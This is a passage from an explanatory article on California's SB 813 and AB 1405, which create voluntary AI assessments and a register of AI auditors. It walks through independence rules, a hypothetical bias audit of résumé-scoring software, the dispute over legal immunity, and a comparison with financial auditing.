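SB 813 expressly leaves companies free to develop and use AI in California without an IVO or an audit. In the EU, by contrast, some biometric systems need a notified body's assessment before sale. A company that hires an IVO gets an assessment it can show to customers and, if someone sues, to a court. The assessment doesn't give the company immunity, and the law does not treat it as a state endorsement. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report doesn't have to include the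 results of any assessment.

### AB 1405: who must register, and what auditors must do

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The agency will probably not apply the ban to a company's own compliance staff, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. Read literally, however, the ban covers those staff when they check the company's controls.

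To register, auditors give the agency their contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws under which they audit, and a written procedure that names the standards they apply. They may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditors. Registration is not a licence and doesn't require an exam. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and some customers may mistake it for an endorsement.

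The independence rules are more demanding. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a client if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement
- evaluate its own work, such as a bias-testing process it designed for the client
- assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit
- let anyone on the audit seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way

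New York's independence test bars people who worked on a tool from auditing it, and California's also bars auditors from checking controls they designed. An earlier draft of California's law would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature weakened that rule, and the final law lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor must give the client a signed report that covers the results, the evidence behind them, and any gaps in the data or access. For example, an auditor who didn't know the race of most applicants would have to disclose that. Where appropriate, the report must also describe how to fix each problem. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for ten years, but doesn't have to send them to the state or publish them.

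If someone reports a violation, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fines. It also provides no specific penalty for auditors who never register, though the Attorney General might be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

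Registration could be expensive for auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could drive out small firms. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it.

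### One vendor's bias audit

Suppose a vendor in San Francisco sells software that scores résumés. An outside firm audits it every year for the vendor's customers in New York and reports an impact ratio of 0.93 for women.

Neither California law requires this audit. A separate California law, which Newsom signed a day later, now requires "independent child safety audits" of companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Illinois's 2026 law requires yearly outside audits of large developers of frontier AI, but those concern safety. AB 1018, a California bill that would have required outside audits of software used for important decisions such as hiring, was still waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026, and Tobey and colleagues do not list it among the employment bills that passed.

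It is less clear whether the vendor's auditor must register. The firm probably won't have to, because it compares selection rates, which are results and not controls, and does so to satisfy a New York City law. A firm is much more likely to have to register if it reviews how the vendor looks for and corrects bias, so that the vendor can comply with California's discrimination law. Even that firm could argue that the vendor's testing procedures aren't "necessary for compliance" because California doesn't require bias testing. The agency can settle the question through regulations.

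As introduced, AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to carry out, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, so the vendor's audit would have been exempt. A later draft of the companion bill, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), covered audits of whether an AI system met minimum legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The legislature replaced that wording, which better suited a test of outputs, with the reference to internal controls. The law now applies more clearly to people who review a company's procedures than to people who measure what its software does.

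Suppose the 0.93 is false because the auditor generated the scores at random, as one New York auditor did, and the true ratio is 0.70. The vendor might notice, because it receives the evidence behind the results, but it has little reason to complain about a figure that makes its software look fairer than it is. An employer that buys the software sees only what the vendor chooses to show it. A rejected applicant could probably get the full report only by suing.

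A registered auditor's own employees may be the most likely to expose its violations. AB 1405 forbids auditors from punishing staff who have reasonable cause to report a violation to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The agency doesn't receive audit reports and has no duty to look for bad audits. New York City's department also waited for complaints and received very few. AB 1405 gives the agency no power to investigate an auditor that doesn't have to register and hasn't registered.

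The public might learn more about this audit under New York's rule than under either California law, because the published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

### The dispute over legal protection

The first version of SB 813 to deal with AI, from March 2025, offered companies much more. Private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI systems, and certification would have been a complete defence if a system injured someone or damaged property, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that Fathom expected only a few organisations, including itself, to qualify as certifiers.

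A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation and that independent experts could set strong standards that companies would have an incentive to follow. According to the committee's analysis, however, immunity would remove a reason to be careful. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

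The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard. Business groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and wanted industry to have a role in the certifying bodies.

| Version of SB 813 | What a pass would mean in court |
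|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence to claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| After amendments agreed in April 2025 | A presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| Final law | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The final wording came from amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do. It covers any claim that an AI system caused harm. The original defence was limited to personal injury and property damage, so it might not have applied to a claim by a rejected job applicant.

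The clause changes little for hiring software, because California's employment regulations already make anti-bias testing relevant evidence. Fixes the auditor suggests under AB 1405 could also become evidence against a vendor that ignored them.

The clause applies only to an audit that follows "a standard identified under this chapter", and it isn't clear which standards those are. The June 2026 draft would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for AI systems. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the idea of a standing body that could keep the standards up to date. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, also supported the two bills. It liked the idea of having the state set goals such as safety and privacy, and having independent experts check whether AI systems met them.

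The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven-member commission could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that each state would write its own incompatible standards. The legislature dropped the commission. The agency must still consider existing standards when it decides who can be an IVO, but it doesn't have to write any for AI systems. The Chamber's objection was reasonable, but without the commission or a replacement, two IVOs could test the same hiring software against different criteria.

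The Chamber, TechNet and two other industry groups that opposed AB 1405 also described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional certification and face legal consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee's analysis similarly concluded that the lack of rules for auditors was the main obstacle to making audits compulsory. On that view, the register prepares the way for later audit requirements. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects such requirements to follow, and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

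### What California took from financial auditing

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have an outside firm audit the accounts they publish. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects that firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise.

| | Audits of listed companies | AI audits under California's two laws |
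|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year | No |
| Must the auditor register? | Yes, with the PCAOB | Yes, from 2029, for covered AI audits |
| Who sets the standards? | The PCAOB | Auditors follow "widely recognized industry standards" if suitable ones exist |
| Who inspects the auditor? | The PCAOB, whether or not anyone has complained | Nobody routinely; the agency may investigate after a report |
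| What can a bad auditor lose? | Money and the right to audit listed companies | Its place on the register, with possible referral to the Attorney General |
| Who sees the auditor's conclusion? | The public | The client |

California adopted registration, independence rules and a long record-keeping period for AI auditors, but not inspections. The records would make inspections fairly simple. If an auditor had falsified five of 40 signed reports, an inspector who checked the evidence for ten chosen at random would have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the five. An auditor accredited under ISO rules may face more regular checks from its accreditation body than from the state.

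Licensed accountants must also register, but they can meet AB 1405's rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. An accountant who falsifies a bias audit therefore risks losing their licence to practise, while most other auditors mainly risk removal from the register. This gives accountants more reason to be honest, but few have experience testing software for bias.
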